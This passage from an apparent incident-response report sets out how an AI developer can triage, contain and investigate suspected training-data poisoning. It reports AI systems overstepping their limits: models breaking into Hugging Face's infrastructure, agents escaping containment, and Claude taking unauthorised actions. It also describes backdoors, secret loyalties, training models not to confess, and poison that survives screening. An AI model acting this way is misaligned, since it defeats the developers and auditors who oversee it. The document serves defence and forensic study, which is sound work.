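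Responders need only a plausible reason to raise an incident's severity tier, but to lower it they need evidence that rules out a step in the worst plausible case. For example, a log might show that an intruder could read files but not change them, or a vendor's older copy might match the delivered file. Good benchmark results are not enough, because a poisoned model can score as well as a clean one. Questioning the model and finding nothing suspicious is not enough either. Lamerton and Roger failed to detect the secret loyalty in their own models when they questioned them without knowing whom the models were loyal to.

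Critics could fairly say these rules will make every incident critical. Responders can nearly always imagine a disaster, nobody wants to be the person who ranked a real attack too low, and evidence for lowering a tier may arrive slowly. If most incidents are in Tier 4, responders can no longer use the tier to decide what to do first, and staff will learn to ignore it.

The scale partly protects against ranking incidents too high. One alarming fact is not enough for Tier 4, and a scenario with a missing step doesn't count. Many incidents will involve data that no training run has read, and these will usually be in Tier 1 whatever the attacker intended. The company should also count how many incidents start in Tier 4 and how many of those drop at the first review. If 15 of the 20 incidents it ranks in a year start in Tier 4 and 13 of those drop, its criteria are too loose.

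The objection still applies at a company whose models do much of the work of building new ones. The role in building other models will often score 4 there, and any incident involving an insider will reach the top tier. But those incidents are more dangerous than the same incidents at a company that makes a customer-service chatbot. When several incidents share a tier, the team should start with the one in which delay does the most damage, such as one involving a model that is currently writing training data.

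### Three hard cases

The table shows how the scale ranks three incidents.

| Dimension | 400 altered documents | Vendor breach | Changed reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim and access | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Training stage | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| What the model can do | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Role in building others | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Reversing the harm | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Tier | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The fictional developer's 400 documents are in Tier 3 largely because of the small internal assistant. The main run alone would be in Tier 2, because it is unfinished and nobody uses its model. But employees already use the assistant to answer questions and draft code that engineers check. The case could return to Tier 2 if the team that distilled the assistant deletes it and access logs show that nobody trained another model on its outputs.

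In the second case, a vendor that supplies fine-tuning examples for a coding agent reports that an intruder had access to its storage for ten days. The vendor doesn't yet know whether the intruder could change files, and nobody has found an altered one. Customers already use the agent, and its developer has assessed the notice and declared a suspected incident. The incident belongs in Tier 3 because the worst plausible case is a backdoor in an agent that runs commands on customers' computers. A ranking based on confirmed damage would put it at the bottom, much like an "unsubstantiated" event in the US system.

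The developer may be able to lower that tier quickly. Files that arrived before the intrusion are unaffected, and hashes that the vendor made before the breach may show that later files weren't altered. If no training run has used the remaining files, every score except the attacker's access falls to 1, and the incident drops to Tier 1.

In the third case, an employee changed a model's reward signal during reinforcement learning without approval. The employee says the change fixed a bug. Colleagues now use the model to write training code for its successor. Nobody altered any documents, so the share of poisoned data is zero. This is still the most severe of the three incidents because the employee had insider access and the model can affect its successor.

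Tier 4 also requires the team to examine everything else the employee could have changed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies attacks that poison fine-tuning examples first and then the preference data that trains a reward model, so the altered reward may be only one part of an attack. The developer can close the suspected incident if the team finds no other unexplained changes and finds a bug report that predates the change, matches it exactly and is stored in a system the employee could not edit. The model will still have been trained with the new reward, and may need retraining if the fix was wrong.

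## Halting training and preserving evidence

The fictional developer's incident is in Tier 3, so responders must start work within an hour. The training run is still going. Stopping it immediately, as many security staff will want to do, would lose the only copy of the model as it stood on day 60 unless an engineer saves it first. Even a careful stop leaves machines idle, at a cost of $1 million a day, while investigators work.

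### The first hours, in order

Digital investigators usually collect the most perishable evidence first. In a training run, that is the live training state, which exists only in the memory of the machines running the job. The times in this table are illustrative.

| Time after declaration | Action | Why at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 minutes | Save the live training state | It disappears if the job stops or crashes |
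| 15–30 minutes | Suspend automatic deletion | A scheduled clean-up could erase older evidence at any time |
| 30 minutes–2 hours | Copy and hash the suspect data and logs | The copies should predate any changes that responders make |
| 2 hours | Cut write access to data, logs and checkpoints | People who lose access may guess why, so the evidence must already be safe |
| 2–3 hours | Block new checkpoints from release | Other teams could otherwise build on them |
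| 3 hours | Pause the run, if the team decides to | Stopping no longer destroys anything |

To resume a halted run almost exactly where it stopped, engineers need to save the model's weights, the optimizer state, the state of the random number generators, and the run's position in the data. The optimizer state is a set of running averages that help determine how far each weight moves at the next step. If engineers save all of these, a false alarm delays the run but does not erase any training progress.

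The emergency save needs a separate location. If the software keeps only the latest few checkpoints, saving to the usual location on day 60 would delete the oldest one. Logs often expire too. If access logs last 40 days, the entries from day 22, when the run first read the vendor's shard, will be deleted on day 62.

Responders should copy everything the vendor delivered, not just the shard with the 400 altered documents, along with the data loader's logs, code and settings. If somebody is deleting files, responders should cut access before copying anything, even though the person will notice. The training job still needs limited write access to save its state.

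Blocking release can wait a few hours because the next weekly checkpoint isn't due until day 63. The block is still necessary if the run is paused, because the emergency save is a new checkpoint that a colleague might load. If the run hasn't yet read some of the vendor's documents, an engineer should make the loader skip them as soon as the live state is safely saved. That may mean restarting the job from the saved state, but that interruption is short compared with a pause of several days.

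Someone also has to record what the responders do. Nelson and colleagues accept anything from a paper logbook to automatic recording of computer sessions, and they recommend restricting who can read the record because it may name employees who have done something wrong. In a poisoning case, the record should be kept on a system where the training team cannot edit it.

### Chain of custody for very large files

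A chain of custody is a record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence, when they held it and what they did with it. It lets an outsider check that nobody could have changed the evidence unnoticed. Nelson and colleagues don't expect formal procedures in every incident, because most malware cases never reach court. Poisoning is more likely to end in a dispute with a vendor, an employee's dismissal or a prosecution, so the developer should use formal procedures at least for the 400 documents, the delivery manifest and the access logs.

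These items are small. A responder copies each one, hashes the copy, signs the hash and stores the copy where nobody can alter it. At every handover, both people sign an entry with the date, the reason and the hash.

A checkpoint is harder to handle. Copying the 14 terabytes estimated earlier for a trillion-parameter model takes about three hours over a 10-gigabit connection. Giving every investigator a copy would be slow and create more files to guard. The developer can instead leave the checkpoint where it is and transfer control of it.

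Engineers first hash the files, splitting the work between many machines. One machine reading a gigabyte per second would need almost four hours, but a hundred would need less than three minutes. They combine the hashes into a single Merkle root, which two people sign and store elsewhere. A storage administrator then locks the files against changes and moves them to an account outside the training team's control. Investigators get read-only access, and the storage system logs each read. Anyone who needs to run the model copies it to an isolated machine and checks the copy's hash before starting.

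The custody record for such a file lists who could change it and when, since nobody physically hands it over. One full copy should still go to separate storage, in case the administrator is the attacker or the original storage fails.

Nelson and colleagues also recommend considering the cost of keeping the hardware and software needed to read the evidence later. A checkpoint is of little use without the code that loads it, so the team should preserve the software environment as well.

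*FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) gives investigators a catalogue of the artifacts that each stage of an AI system's life leaves behind. It includes things a training engineer might not think to save, such as partly processed copies of the data, the programs that processed them, and records of negotiations with a data supplier and payments to it. Other companies hold some of these artifacts, so the fictional developer should ask its vendor in writing, on the first day, to stop deleting its own copies and logs.

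Staeves and colleagues judge that investigators can obtain most training artifacts with established methods, but working out from those artifacts how particular data affected a model requires techniques that do not yet exist. This is a good reason to preserve more than the team can currently analyse, because a checkpoint that is uninformative now may become useful as methods improve. Staeves and colleagues tested their catalogue on only one case, a US investigation involving an Uber self-driving car, and do not claim it is complete.

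CoSAI acknowledges that storage is finite and advises organisations to decide what to retain when they design a system. If the fictional developer can't keep everything, it should keep the checkpoints from days 21 and 28, which were saved before and after the run first used the vendor's shard, and the saved state from day 60. The checkpoints between days 28 and 60 are less valuable, except the one from day 49, which the internal assistant is based on.

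Carefully preserved evidence may still be false, because an attacker can fabricate it. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure during an internal test of their hacking ability. *SEC536*, a course from the security training company SANS, describes an attacker that left partly invented evidence. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because its staff could not tell stray test code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Responders should therefore collect records of the same event from systems with different administrators, such as the storage service, the network and the vendor's systems.

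### Whether to halt at once

People who want to halt a run at once usually argue that further training makes the model worse, destroys evidence, spreads the problem and wastes money.

Further training makes the poisoning worse only if the run is still reading suspect data. Once the loader skips everything from the vendor, the model learns nothing more from the 400 documents, but the run may still be reading poisoned data if the attacker used other routes that investigators haven't found. A run can't overwrite a saved state in locked storage, so after the first three hours there is little need to halt training to preserve evidence.

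A better argument for halting training is that the compromise could spread. Blocking checkpoints stops other teams from building on the model, but a running job also holds credentials for the company's storage. An intruder who controls the job could use them to alter other teams' data. Responders can end that risk only by stopping the job and revoking its credentials.

The argument about money is wrong if the developer pays for its machines whether or not it uses them. Let *p* be the probability that the poisoning is real, *d* the number of days the inquiry takes and *c* the daily cost of compute. Assume the developer still has the day-21 checkpoint and must discard all work since then if the poisoning is confirmed. During the inquiry, it can leave the machines idle, continue the run, or restart from day 21 without the suspect data.

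| Choice | Loss if poisoning is real | Loss if it is a false alarm | Expected loss | With *p* = 0.69, *d* = 3, *c* = $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | *d·c* | *d·c* | *d·c* | $3.0 million |
| Continue | *d·c* | 0 | *p·d·c* | $2.07 million |
| Restart from day 21 | 0 | *d·c* | (1 − *p*)*·d·c* | $0.93 million |

If the poisoning is real, the developer must discard any work it adds to the current run, whereas a restarted run will already be three days into the repair. If it is a false alarm, the developer discards the restarted run and returns to the saved day-60 state. The table omits the 39 days of work since day 21 because the developer loses them in all three cases if the poisoning is real and keeps them otherwise.

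The 69% probability comes from the earlier example of a scanner flag combined with a breach notice. Idling is never the cheapest choice when only compute is counted. Restarting costs less than continuing only when *p* is above 50%. At 12.5%, the threshold for declaring a suspected incident, the expected loss is about $0.38 million for continuing and about $2.63 million for restarting, so a developer that has only just reached the threshold should usually keep the run going.

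A pause can still be right because it may prevent harms that the table leaves out. It is better than continuing if it prevents more than (1 − *p*)·*d*·*c*, or $0.93 million here, in other expected harm. Suppose an intruder who controls the job could do $20 million of damage to other teams' training runs. A pause is then better than continuing if it lowers the chance of that damage by more than about five percentage points. To be better than a safe restart, it would have to prevent more than *p*·*d*·*c*, or $2.07 million, in other expected harm.

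These figures depend on the machines having no other use. If other teams could do work on them worth 80% of their cost, a three-day pause would cost only $0.6 million and be the cheapest choice. Before lending out the machines, the developer should make sure that no intruder has access to them.

Restarting training is safe only after the developer has closed the attacker's route in. If the vendor was the route, blocking its deliveries may be enough. Banerjee and Aarne describe a harder, fictional case in which foreign intelligence officers steal several engineers' credentials, study the company's data filters from inside, and plant poison in public code in a form the filters will not catch. Blocking one vendor would not stop this attack, and the intruders could watch the developer prepare the new run.

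To include this risk, let *r* be the chance that, if the poisoning is real, the restarted run is poisoned too. The expected loss from restarting rises to (1 − *p* + *p·r*)*·d·c*. With *p* at 0.69, restarting has a higher expected loss than continuing once *r* is above about 55%. This still understates the loss from restarting, since the new run could train for weeks before anyone noticed the poisoning.

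The longer the inquiry lasts, the more harm a pause must prevent to be justified, although the length does not change which choice uses the least compute. In workshop slides, In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, warns that finding out why an AI system went wrong can take weeks, and recommends a short-term containment plan for that period. At the fictional developer's costs, a three-week pause would have to prevent about $6.5 million of other harm. Each pause should therefore have an expiry time, after which the run resumes or restarts unless somebody makes a new case for waiting.

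Based on these figures, the fictional developer should let the run continue while blocking the vendor and verifying the day-21 checkpoint, then restart from that checkpoint without any of the vendor's data. If it finds signs of an intruder on the training machines, it should pause the run first.

### Whether halting warns the attacker

An attacker who sees the run stop may delete traces, hide a second way in or disappear before anyone can identify them. Some organisations gather more evidence first by moving the intruder into a sandbox, an isolated copy of a system. Nelson and colleagues advise consulting the legal department before doing this and warn that the delay can be dangerous, because the intruder may gain more access or reach other systems. In-Q-Tel says an incident response policy should include guidance on when to watch an intruder and when to stop them.

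How much an attacker can learn from a halt depends on who they are. Someone who planted documents on a public website probably cannot see the training cluster. A vendor's employee might learn something from a sudden request for old files. An insider, or an intruder using an engineer's account, could see the job stop within minutes.

The order of the first actions can reduce the risk of alerting the attacker. Saving a checkpoint and copying logs look like ordinary maintenance, so responders can do both first without giving the attacker much reason to worry. Training runs also stop for hardware faults, so a pause without an announced reason reveals less than revoking one person's account. But secrecy is not a good reason to leave a known intruder with write access. If the team wants to watch the intruder, it should first secure the evidence and block the intruder's access to live data, then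 watch only for a fixed number of hours.

### What false alarms do to the rule

If the company halts a run for every suspicion, staff may stop reporting suspicions. After the third or fourth false alarm, an engineer who sees a failed hash check will be tempted to explain it away. On average, seven in eight incidents that only just meet the 12.5% threshold will be false alarms, and idling for three days in all eight would cost $24 million.

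This is a good objection to automatic halting, but it barely applies to preservation. Storing the live state would cost about $1,400 a month at the storage price used earlier, and copying the logs takes a few hours of staff time. A company can afford to do both for every suspected incident, even if most suspicions turn out to be wrong. It should therefore automate preservation and decide separately whether to pause training, based on the probability of poisoning and the harm a pause would prevent. Engineers can then report a suspicion without committing the company to a $3 million pause.

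### What published guidance recommends

*LLM Data Poisoning Response*, a community playbook with no official standing, comes closest to a published rule for halting training at once. It gives responders 30 minutes to roll back to the last known-good checkpoint, stop all training and fine-tuning, and quarantine the suspected data sources. It has no step for saving the live state, and its section on collecting evidence comes after containment. Rolling back first also assumes that the team already knows which checkpoint is good.

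The same playbook has a decision table with more cautious advice. If staff find suspect documents but no confirmed effect on a model in production, they freeze the intake of new data and keep investigating. A team that found the fictional developer's 400 documents would stop the run under the list of immediate actions but continue it under the decision table. The table's advice is better for a run with no users.

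CoSAI rightly has responders make forensic copies before containment. It also advises them to document each containment action and consider its effect on the business, but it includes no step for saving a training run's live state.

Nelson and colleagues suggest letting security software contain some incidents automatically, for example by halting an infected container (a packaged program running in isolation from others). This could also put the live state at risk, because training jobs often run in containers. If the software halted one without saving its state, the fictional developer would lose the evidence as well as the four days of training since the day-56 checkpoint, worth $4 million. A developer should either exempt training jobs from automatic halting or make the software save their state first.

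*AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, lists freezing fine-tuning pipelines and rolling back to known-safe checkpoints among the actions an AI provider may need to take. It describes developing playbooks for such actions as work organisations could still do, and ranks that work third for cost-effectiveness.

NIST was also still gathering ideas in May 2026, when it held a workshop on AI incidents. The booklet of abstracts, NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), includes a talk by Robert Saul, who runs a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services. Saul argues that the ordinary planning cycle still applies, but that containment decisions become more complex, for instance when a team must choose whether to roll back a model. In another abstract, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity warns that forensic work fails unless the organisation has captured,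 before the incident, what it needs to reproduce a system's behaviour. Nelson, who co-wrote NIST's incident response guide, asks in the workshop slides *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026) which example incidents would justify new guidance. A training run that might have to stop because of suspected poisoning would be a good candidate.

### How developers have paused training

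No large developer appears to have published a rule for pausing a training run when it suspects poisoning. Several paused training in 2026 for other reasons, so they can pause and will sometimes accept the delay.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest deployment models while it tightened and tested its research environments. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run but continued smaller training runs and evaluations. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) also describes a partial pause, which is closer to the case-by-case approach than to a rule that stops everything. Holding back a run before it starts is easier than stopping one on day 60, because there is no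 live state to lose.

Anthropic also paused some of its training after Claude took unauthorised actions (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). The company had said that it would not need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails. That is a poor assumption for a playbook, because a developer that never expects to stop a run has little reason to practise stopping one.

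OpenAI paused training again in late September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the security upgrades the company had made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. The behaviour of AI agents caused this pause, not poisoned data, but a developer that restarts a poisoned run too early faces the same problem. If it has misunderstood how the attacker got in, it bears the expense of the first pause and then has to stop again.

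TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch failed in the September incident. The fictional developer should therefore practise saving and stopping a real job, and have a second way to stop it that doesn't depend on the training software.

According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to pause again in future. A team's confidence is hard for anyone else to check, and it tends to grow while machines stand idle. The fictional developer's playbook should instead require a second person to verify, before the run restarts, that the vendor's account no longer works, that the loader's list contains none of the vendor's files, that the day-21 checkpoint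 matches its original hash, and that the access logs show no unexplained writes since responders cut access.

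## Investigating what was altered and whether the model learned it

The fictional developer now has its evidence in locked storage. Its investigators must establish how the 400 altered documents got into the training data, what was changed in them, and whether the model learned anything from the changes. Answering one of these questions does little to settle the others. For example, the investigators could prove that a vendor's employee rewrote the documents and still not know whether the model behaves differently.

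### Where to look first

FALC, the catalogue of artifacts that Staeves and colleagues published in November 2026, covers seven stages of an AI system's life: governance and quality assurance, data acquisition, data preparation, model development, model integration, deployment and use. Unlike most life-cycle models, FALC deliberately doesn't put the stages in order, because developers repeat, overlap and skip them, and a fixed order might lead an investigator to ignore everything after the stage where the crime took place.

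FALC classes poisoning under data acquisition if somebody altered the data before the developer obtained it, and under data preparation if somebody altered it afterwards. At the preparation stage, investigators have to find out which transformations the data went through, what it looked like before and after them, and what effect they had. Operating-system records of which programs ran and which files they modified can survive when other traces are gone. If an AI system labelled or rewrote the data, investigators need to examine that system too, since it may have introduced the change.

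Staeves and colleagues also judge whether forensic techniques are good enough to answer each question. The table gives their verdicts on the questions relevant to poisoning.

| Question | Main evidence | Obtaining the evidence | Analysing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | Access logs, network records, payments | Established techniques | Established techniques |
| What state was it in on arrival? | Raw data, storage, access logs | Established techniques | Existing techniques need adapting |
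| How did it change during preparation? | Prepared and partly prepared data, processing pipelines | Established techniques | Existing techniques need adapting |
| Did an AI system change it? | The AI system and its inputs | Existing techniques need adapting | New techniques needed |
| What effect would it have on the model? | All the data and systems above | Not applicable | New techniques needed |

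Staeves and colleagues advise investigators to start with governance records, such as audit results and version histories, and to examine the model itself only as a last resort. This is good advice for working out how the data got in and what changed. But the developer can't wait long to find out whether the model learned the altered data, because the answer affects whether it keeps 39 days of training. The developer can also retrain the model without the suspect data and see what changes, which the criminal investigators that Staeves and colleagues write for can seldom do.

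### How the data got in

The investigators should first compare three versions of the shard: the vendor's copy, the version whose hash the developer recorded on arrival, and the current file.

| Vendor's copy and arrival hash | Arrival hash and current file | Where the alteration probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Differ | In the developer's storage |
| Differ | Match | In the vendor's export or during the transfer |
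| Match | Match | At the vendor or its suppliers, before the vendor made its copy |
| Differ | Differ | In more than one place |

If the file changed in the developer's storage, the investigators next need to find out when. With 32 nightly versions, an engineer can find the right night in five comparisons by checking the middle version and then repeatedly halving the range that contains the change. The access logs for that night are short enough to read in full. The investigators list every account and automated job that wrote to the shard that night and match each write to an approved change. They should follow up any unexplained write, including by checking it against separately administered login records.

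If the log has gaps or a suspect could have edited it, the absence of unexplained writes is weak evidence that the shard was not altered in storage. The evidence is much stronger if the shard still matches a hash recorded on arrival that nobody on the training team could change. Investigators can then stop looking for a change in storage, but the data loader could still have altered documents in memory. To check this, they can run some of the vendor's documents through a preserved copy of the loader and compare the output with the input.

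If the evidence points to the vendor, the developer depends on logs it doesn't control. Staeves and colleagues note that an artifact's location determines which jurisdiction and legal process apply, so investigators may be unable to obtain the artifact.

### What somebody changed

If the vendor has the original documents, a line-by-line comparison will show every insertion and deletion. If it doesn't, investigators can look for what the altered documents have in common. Software can convert each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and group documents with similar embeddings. Suppose 370 of the 400 documents form a group that shares an unusual phrase, while the other 30 share only a subject. Investigators can then search for both patterns, which may reflect two separate aims of the attacker.

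Responders should search the vendor's other deliveries first, then anything with the same author, upload account or web domain, and finally the whole dataset. Comparing passages works better than comparing whole documents, because a short insertion barely changes the embedding of a long text. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) does this for computer code by splitting each file into functions and scoring the file by its closest-matching function.

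Someone then has to read the results, and a language model can help. Lamerton and Roger had a model rate how concerning each conversation was in random samples of 100. When 3.125% of the data was poisoned, the model gave three conversations the highest rating, and one of them was poisoned. The sample is small, but two false alarms in about 97 clean conversations is a rate of about 2%, which is far too high for scanning whole shards. The developer should therefore use such a monitor only after a search has reduced the number of conversations to check.

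Investigators can't rule out poisoning by reading a document, however carefully. In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon describes Phantom Transfer, an attack that Draganov and colleagues published in 2026. They prompted one model to love the United Kingdom, collected its answers to general questions and removed every overt reference to the country. Other models trained on those answers still became pro-British, even models from a different family. The attack also worked when the data was screened by a model that had been told exactly how the attack worked, and when a separate model paraphrased every example.

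Phantom Transfer changed only the models' sentiment, and nobody knows whether it could plant a more complex behaviour. It is still a good reason to clear the vendor's documents by checking where they came from, such as by matching them to a copy from before the breach, rather than because they look harmless.

### Tracing behaviour back to the data

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to something a model does. A common method uses influence functions, which estimate how the model's output would change if engineers removed one example and retrained:

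influence of *z* on *q* = *g*(*q*)ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · *g*(*z*)

Here *z* is a training document and *q* is the output under investigation. The gradient *g* describes how small changes to each weight would affect the model's error on a text. If the gradients for *z* and *q* point in similar directions, training on *z* probably made *q* more likely. *H* describes how the slope of the training error changes as the weights move, and its inverse corrects for that change. For a large model, *H* is too big to compute exactly, so practical methods approximate it or, in the simplest case, leave it out.

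The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, which rarely happens with large models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested how well the formula works anyway. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each model, they trained a twin from the same starting weights but left out every sentence their filters had linked to a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then took cases that only the original model got right and checked whether influence scores picked out the omitted sentences.

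With the best method for each grammatical pattern, between 30% and 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. Many of the other high-scoring sentences were related to the pattern in some way. For the pattern with the 30% result, ordinary keyword search was right every time. A high influence score is therefore a reason to read a document, but it isn't enough evidence to accuse its supplier.

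Poisoning is especially hard to trace this way because it usually depends on many examples, and removing any one of them changes very little. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, found that influence scores had less than 69% precision and recall on a poisoned image classifier. (Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that get flagged.) Their alternative, presented at a security conference in 2022, looks for groups. It starts with one input that the model has misclassified because of the attack:

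1. Split the training examples into two clusters according to how they affect the model's weights.
2. Fine-tune the model to forget one cluster, then give it the same input again.
3. If the attack is at least as strong as before, treat that cluster as innocent and set it aside.
4. Split what remains and repeat until there is nothing more to remove.

Across six attacks on image and malware classifiers, this method had at least 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall. But poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data in the standard backdoor tests, compared with 0.00002% in the fictional developer's dataset.

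Later researchers extended the idea. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) look for malicious participants when many parties train a shared model, each on its own data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces a language model's behaviour through its internal representations. With 5% of a fine-tuning set poisoned, the method's precision was close to 100%, while gradient-based methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so alike.

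Gao and colleagues built CodeTracer for models that complete computer code. Given a harmful completion, CodeTracer uses a language model to describe the unsafe behaviour, searches for the 500 most similar training files, and uses the language model again to decide which of them contain the same behaviour. In tests with 80,000 clean files and usually 20 poisoned ones, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while the method from *Poison Forensics* missed between 17% and 89%. In one test, CodeTracer also flagged 40 clean files. This false-alarm rate rounds to zero, but because only 20 files were poisoned, about two-thirds of the flagged files were clean.

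CodeTracer identifies files by resemblance, so it can't show on its own that a file caused the behaviour. Gao and colleagues tested causation separately by removing the files it had identified, after which the attacks worked at most 3% of the time. They assume that users report bad outputs honestly. An attacker could fabricate a report to get an innocent supplier blamed, so a person should reproduce the output before anyone traces it.

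All these tracing methods start from a bad output, but the fictional developer has only documents. Because the influence formula treats *z* and *q* alike, the developer's investigators could run it in reverse, scoring a large set of possible outputs against the 400 documents to see which ones the documents would encourage. Sindlinger and colleagues tested only the usual direction, so the investigators should use the results as ideas for tests. If no output stands out, that is very weak evidence that the documents had no effect, since the set may not have included the output they encourage.

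### Auditing the model for planted behaviour

If the altered documents share an unusual phrase, investigators can add it to a few thousand prompts and compare the model's answers with and without it. Without a candidate phrase, they have to search for a trigger. Kwon explains how an older method, Neural Cleanse, does this for classifiers. For each label, it calculates the smallest change to an input that would make the model choose it. A backdoor acts as a shortcut, so the attacker's label needs an unusually small change. The method is hard to apply to a language model, which can write almost anything and so has no short list of labels to check.

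A behavioural audit looks for the effect instead of the trigger. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. The fictional developer has the same access as the successful team, but one game is not enough to estimate how often such an audit works.

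Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or loyalty to a country. For each behaviour, they combined two methods of planting it with two methods of training the model not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

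The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write varied pieces of text for the target to continue. With that tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all on those with the stronger training against confession. The fictional developer's investigators should therefore check whether the 400 documents resemble descriptions of the behaviour or example conversations before they decide how much to trust an audit.

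Responders can also use an audit's success rate to judge how much a clean result should reassure them. Let *p* be the probability before the audit that the model has learned a planted behaviour, and *s* the chance that the audit would find the behaviour if the model has learned it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability after a clean result is *p*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *p·s*).

| Chance that the audit would find the behaviour | Probability before | Probability after a clean audit |
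|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 35.5% | 50% | 39% |
| 58% | 50% | 30% |

Repeating the same audit helps less than the formula predicts, because each method misses some behaviours more often than others. Using chat alone, the agent in AuditBench identified one behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and another in only 17. When it could also read summaries of conversations from a separate auditing tool, it identified the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. After one audit finds nothing, the developer should switch to a different method.

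Investigators can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to recognise something, such as whether the model is lying. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on four large language models and found that access to one internal layer gave most of the benefit. Adding more layers sometimes made the probes worse at recognising unfamiliar kinds of lies. Lamerton and Roger cite work in which simple probes detected backdoored models, but whether this works on models trained to deceive is an open question.

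Tools that read or alter activations helped only modestly in AuditBench. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. A probe may find nothing because it was never trained on examples of the behaviour being investigated. Staeves and colleagues write that methods for explaining a model's output have uncertainty that has not been quantified, and that this makes the results hard to defend in court.

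Outside investigators may be unable to run these tests. Goyal and colleagues recount that, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, three researchers conducted the only external investigation, spending six days on seven agreed questions. The researchers could not query the main model involved, so they could not have tested it this way.

### Looking for a loyalty instead of a trigger

Trigger search relies on a consistent link between an input and a harmful response. Kwon argues that a secret loyalty may not create one, because the model judges for itself when to act and what to do. A model loyal to a company might help that company in one conversation and hold back in the next because it infers that someone is watching. Such a model would have no fixed trigger phrase and no shortcut of the kind Neural Cleanse detects. Trigger search is still useful if the loyalty needs a password.

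According to Kwon, a trigger can be almost anything, but only a limited number of governments, companies and individuals could plausibly have a model trained to serve them. Investigators can therefore list these principals and test for each one. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, makes the same argument.

To test for one principal, investigators write scenarios in which the model could help or harm it, then repeat them with similar principals as controls. Lamerton and Roger's questioning failed when the auditor didn't know the principal, even if the auditor knew what activated the loyalty. When the auditor knew the principal, the success rate was between 0% and 17%, depending on the model and technique. When the auditor knew both, one of the models showed the behaviour in 18% of tests for the real principal and 4% to 8% for four others.

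The controls are essential because the scenarios themselves can elicit loyal-looking answers. In automated audits with both pieces of information, this led one model with no planted loyalty to give such answers 70% of the time. The search can also be large. Testing 100 principals under 20 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 40,000 conversations, so the fictional developer should start with anyone the 400 documents mention unusually often.

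Even a clear result wouldn't prove poisoning. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes how Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some political questions in July 2025. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. A probe for loyalty to Musk would probably have detected the behaviour, but investigators would need the training records to tell whether anybody had planted it.

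### The paired-run test

The most direct way to learn whether the suspect data changed the model is to train it with and without that data, which the day-21 checkpoint makes possible. Suppose the read log shows that the training run read all 400 documents between days 22 and 24.

1. Engineers verify the day-21 checkpoint and copy it to isolated machines.
2. Run A repeats the three days of training exactly as they happened.
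3. Run B uses the same settings and order, but replaces everything from the vendor with clean documents of similar length and subject.
4. Run C repeats run B with the documents in a different order, to show how much two clean runs differ by chance.
5. Engineers save several checkpoints from each run and give them all the same brief fine-tuning, because the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted hardly showed until the models had learned the format of a conversation.
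6. Testers who don't know which run is which give every model the same prompts, based on the phrases, subjects and principals in the altered documents, along with a broad set of ordinary prompts.

Run B has to leave out all the vendor's data. If the run left out only the 400 documents and the vendor's other files contained more poison, both models would learn from that poison and the test would miss it.

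If A and B differ much more than B and C do, the suspect data probably caused the difference. If a phrase makes model A run a suspicious command in 90 of 3,000 prompts, while B and C never do, the investigators have found a backdoor. They should then try the phrase on the saved day-60 model and the internal assistant, because later training may have weakened the behaviour or distillation may not have passed it on. If no model runs the command in 3,000 prompts, the true rate for such prompts is probably below 0.1%.

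Testers who don't know a backdoor's trigger might notice the backdoor more easily in an early checkpoint from a short training run than in a finished model. Lamerton and Roger trained a model with a simple backdoor and found that, early in training, it also misbehaved on ordinary inputs without the trigger. The rate peaked at 21% of those inputs after about 1,000 examples and fell to 1% by 16,000.

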